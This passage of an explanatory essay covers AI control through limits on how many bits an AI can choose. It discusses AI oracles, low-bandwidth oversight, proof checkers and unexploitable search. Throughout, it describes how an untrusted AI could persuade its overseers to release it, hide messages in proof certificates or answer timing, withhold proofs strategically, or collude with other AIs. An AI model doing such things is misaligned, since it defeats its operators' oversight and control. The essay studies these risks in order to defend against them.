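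The bound comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They study researchers who test one idea after another on the same data. Each result reveals something about the data, so it can lead the researchers to a pattern that exists only in that data set. If the results so far take only b bits, they can lead to at most 2ᵇ different next tests.

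The same argument works for a reader, with the reader's state in place of the data. This state includes everything that affects how the reader responds, such as knowledge, mood and tiredness. Each message has some probability of causing the bad event, taken over all the states the reader might be in. Even an AI that knows the reader's state can cause the bad event only if at least one message would cause it in that state. The probability that such a message exists is at most the sum of the probabilities for all 2ᵇ messages, which is 2ᵇ·p because p is their average.

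For example, suppose there are four messages and each works on a different 1% of readers. A message chosen at random works 1% of the time, but an AI that knows which kind of reader it faces succeeds 4% of the time. If one message worked on 4% of readers and the other three on nobody, the AI could succeed 4% of the time without knowing which kind of reader it faced.

The bound is useful only if p is smaller than 2⁻ᵇ. If one message always works, p is at least 2⁻ᵇ and the bound is 100% or more, which is correct because the AI can send that message. For the 4,700 bits of a persuasive conversation, p would have to be below 2⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰, and no experiment could show that a probability is that small.

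p is unknown even for short messages. To get a bound of one in a thousand for 10-bit messages, researchers would have to try about three million random messages without a bad event, and that gives only 95% confidence. Each additional bit doubles the number of trials. The result may also stop holding if the reader changes jobs or gets more tired.

The number b measures how much the AI can choose, which may be far less than the length of the text. If people wrote a contract with 1,000 clauses and the AI only names the one a lawyer should read, the AI chooses about 10 bits, however long the clause is. If the AI wrote a 50-word clause itself, it would choose about 660 bits. When a verifier picks public comments at random for an expert to judge, the AI can't influence what the expert reads, provided it can't alter the comments.

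Dwork and colleagues also give a version of the bound that depends on how much a message reveals about the hidden data, which here is the reader's state. If no message makes any state more than 2ᵏ times as likely as before, the bad event is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be if the AI sent the same messages to readers at random. An AI that knows little about its reader therefore gains little from adapting its messages to them. The limit must hold for every message and state, not just on average. If messages carry an average of one bit of information about the reader, an event that would otherwise happen once in a million cases can happen in 2.5% of them, because the AI can send ordinary messages most of the time and occasionally one that exactly fits its reader's state.

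Repeated messages weaken the bound. If a 10-bit message has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, whatever the reader has read before, then a hundred of them have at most a 10% chance. But tests on fresh readers don't measure the risk to someone who has already read 99 messages. Without evidence about such readers, the operators have to treat the hundred messages as a single 1,000-bit message, and the factor becomes 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

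### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that relies on short messages. Their "oracle" is an untrusted AI that can only answer questions, unlike the trusted oracles of complexity theory. They assume it wants to escape its operators' control and that at least one possible answer would persuade someone to release it. The operators therefore restrict it to a list of answers they believe are safe, which in the strictest version contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the operators estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones.

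The AI must also care only about its reward for the current answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several answers. Several AIs could also split a message among themselves. Suppose the operators consider five bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they asked one AI for the first five bits and another for the last five, the two AIs could together send any 10-bit message. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, splitting the answer this way is safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

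The AI may also prefer answers that become true because it gives them. If it has to name the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share because the AI named it, and raise its price. The design works best for questions whose right answer doesn't change when people hear what the AI said. Some answers are hard to score even in hindsight, such as which research project is the most promising. For these, the operators could fund both the AI's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turned out.

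Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a design that allows long answers. The system occasionally hides a randomly chosen answer from everyone and later scores it automatically. It rewards the AI only for hidden answers, so the AI gains nothing by influencing readers. However, the AI predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do.

Both designs restrict what people can ask. In *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such an AI, Armstrong acknowledges that users can't have long discussions with it to clarify terms.

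### Reviewers who see only small pieces

Paul Christiano's low-bandwidth oversight is meant to handle large questions while showing each reviewer very little. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he imagines many copies of a careful person working on a question. One copy splits the question into smaller ones and passes them to other copies, which split them again until the pieces are too simple to divide. An "attack" is a sequence of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Using ten copies instead of one doesn't protect against an attack they all read, because it would work on all of them. But no copy will read an attack if every piece is simpler than the simplest attack.

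Christiano measures a question's complexity by the chance that it would come up if the person picked questions at random in various sensible ways. A question with probability 2⁻ᵏ has a complexity of k bits. A part of a question is simpler than the original if it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 parts, each part has to leave out about five bits of the original.

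He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ such questions contain no attack, and unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or roughly two and seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Both numbers are guesses. He estimates that ten people could generate about two million questions a year, so generating the 100 million needed to test even the smaller number would take them 50 years. He expects some deliberate searching to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

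Random sampling would also leave gaps. If 100 million questions are all equally likely, 100 million random draws miss about 37% of them, and an AI could choose one of the untested questions.

The main objection to low-bandwidth oversight is that it gives up too much ability. For example, a translator may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how. If no reviewer is allowed to read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Each reviewer sees so little that a table of fixed answers could replace them, so any further ability has to come from how the group combines those answers. Some researchers doubt that such a system could compete with AI systems built without this restriction.

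Christiano accepts that the group will lose some skills. He hopes that enough copies together could still solve arbitrarily hard problems and learn to use outside experts safely, but he leaves open whether this would work. The limit is severe in the case of the contract, because a lawyer can't judge a clause from seven words, and a 50-word AI-written clause exceeds even the 100 bits that Christiano considers unsafe.

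### Proofs that only a program reads

An argument can't persuade a program that follows a fixed procedure. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post, suggests having the AI send mathematical proofs to a proof checker, which outputs one bit and deletes the proof. Interactive proofs work the same way if the program exchanges all the messages with the AI and outputs only its verdict.

The program has to handle every possible message correctly, including ones that no honest prover would send. Algebraic protocols make this fairly easy. For example, in the 20-round sum-check protocol with the 31-bit prime, the AI sends 60 numbers of 31 bits each, and the program can reject anything that doesn't have this form. A trained verifier doesn't have this protection, because a message may influence it much as it would influence a person.

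Even with fixed code, the AI can choose not to supply a valid proof. The operators then can't tell whether the claim is false, the AI couldn't find a proof, or it withheld one. By withholding some proofs, the AI can influence what the operators ask next. It can also send a signal by answering quickly or slowly. The post suggests releasing every verdict at a fixed time and deciding in advance which question will follow each possible series of verdicts. Its author still considers strategic refusal a potentially fatal problem.

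The operators can reduce this freedom by limiting the number of failures. A thousand verdicts can carry up to 1,000 bits. If the operators stop using the AI after its third failure, only about 167 million sequences of verdicts are possible, so the AI can convey only about 27 bits. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea to let researchers test many ideas on one data set, as long as few of the tests have surprising results. The drawback is that an honest AI also fails sometimes, especially on hard problems.

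One bit is often not enough, either. If a program confirms only that some design meets a specification, engineers still don't know how to build it.

### Choosing among valid proofs

To get the design itself, the operators have to read something that the AI has chosen. The correct answer to a precise question, such as whether a formula is satisfiable, depends only on the question, but the AI can often choose among several pieces of evidence for that answer, called certificates. Reading a certificate is therefore less safe than reading only the answer "yes". For example, if 100 of a formula's variables can be true or false without affecting whether the formula is satisfied, an AI that sends values that satisfy the formula can hide any 100 bits in those variables, enough for 12 characters of text.

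The proofs for greatest common divisors have the same weakness. For 212 and 159, the AI can send 4 and −5, or −2 and 3, instead of 1 and −1. If the verifier accepts numbers up to 5,000 in absolute value, there are 2,500 valid pairs, so the AI can hide about 11 bits in a 28-bit proof. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the first number to be 0, 1 or 2, which leaves 1 and −1 as the only valid pair.

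Some proofs, such as the one-message and sum-check proofs for disjointness, are already almost unique, but this restricts only the messages that pass the check. An AI can still send any message that fails it, and that message could influence a person who reads it. A program therefore has to finish the check before a person reads anything.

For other problems, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests asking for the shortest certificate and, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order. The AI then has to prove that no earlier certificate exists. It can do this in steps by answering questions such as "Is there a certificate of this length that starts with 0110?" A program can confirm a "yes" by checking a certificate and then deleting it, but the AI needs an interactive proof for a "no".

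A certificate of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 such questions, and the proofs of "no" may be too hard for any AI to produce. For a formula with 1,000 variables, the standard sum-check proof requires the prover to add up values for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings of the variables, unless it can find a shortcut. A certificate can also be harmful even if the AI couldn't choose it. For example, the first program in alphabetical order that meets a specification may still have a security hole.

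### When many answers are equally good

A request for research advice or for a large program has too many good answers to list. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes how an AI could exploit this by giving only answers that score well, but consistently picking the ones that serve a hidden aim or carry a hidden message. For instance, it might recommend sensible experiments but never mention the ones that would expose it.

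One remedy from theoretical computer science requires a random k-bit hash of the answer to equal zero. This rules out all but about one answer in 2ᵏ, and k can increase until the quality of the answers starts to drop. But the AI has to try about 2ᵏ answers to find one that fits. About a million attempts, for k = 20, is feasible, but variable names, comments and spacing can give a long program thousands of bits of freedom, far more than a 20-bit hash removes. UK AISI also points out that the AI can keep the harmful content and vary the wording until the hash equals zero.

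Pfau and Irving instead want to train the AI to choose at random among good answers, using a game between two AIs:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that flags some answers as bad.
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the test. If the test doesn't flag it, she wins.
3. If the test flags it, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that is about as good and that his test doesn't flag. Otherwise Alice wins.

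If Alice favours certain answers, Bob can choose a test that flags them. If she has unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to pick uniformly among the best answers. At least half of her answers are then harmless, provided every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart of similar quality. Restricting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe could keep Alice from merely varying variable names.

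A guarantee of one half is weak. In the comments on the post, a critic objected that Bob could just as well flag harmless answers, which would push an honest Alice towards harmful ones. The reply was that the game mainly aims to stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden goal over many answers, and that she would find this difficult if she had to choose at random. The critic preferred to penalise answers that differ from what a skilled person would write, but this requires people who can do the task. The game also fails if Alice and Bob share a hidden goal and cooperate. Pfau and Irving report no experiments and leave open whether the game works for AIs with limited computing power.

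### Fewer bits but more turns

For disjointness on a million items, the AI has to send about 62,000 bits in a single message but only about 2,000 in a conversation. The conversation gives the AI fewer bits to choose but more turns, and it can adapt each new message to the verifier's latest reply.

In a sum-check conversation, Alice finds out only at the end whether the polynomials were true. The operators therefore can't treat the conversation as a series of short, separately verified messages, and the protocol doesn't meet Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition that the operators check each answer before they ask for the next.

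The danger of additional turns depends on what the verifier's replies reveal. The AI learns nothing about the reader from random challenges, but a person's questions show what they doubt and don't understand, and the AI can shape its next answer accordingly.

The verifier could derive its challenges from a hash, as in Micali's method, so that the proof is a single message. That proof is hundreds of kilobytes long, however, and no longer unique. An AI that can change unimportant positions in the committed string can try about a million versions until 20 bits of the root match a message it has chosen. Zero-knowledge proofs leave even more room for such messages, because they contain random masks that the prover chooses.

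If a program can do all the checking, it can exchange messages with the AI and show people only the verdict, so the additional turns matter little. In debates about human judgement, a program can manage most of the moves, but a person still has to answer the last question. If one of the AIs wrote that question, the person reads hundreds of bits that the AI chose before anyone knows whether its argument was honest.
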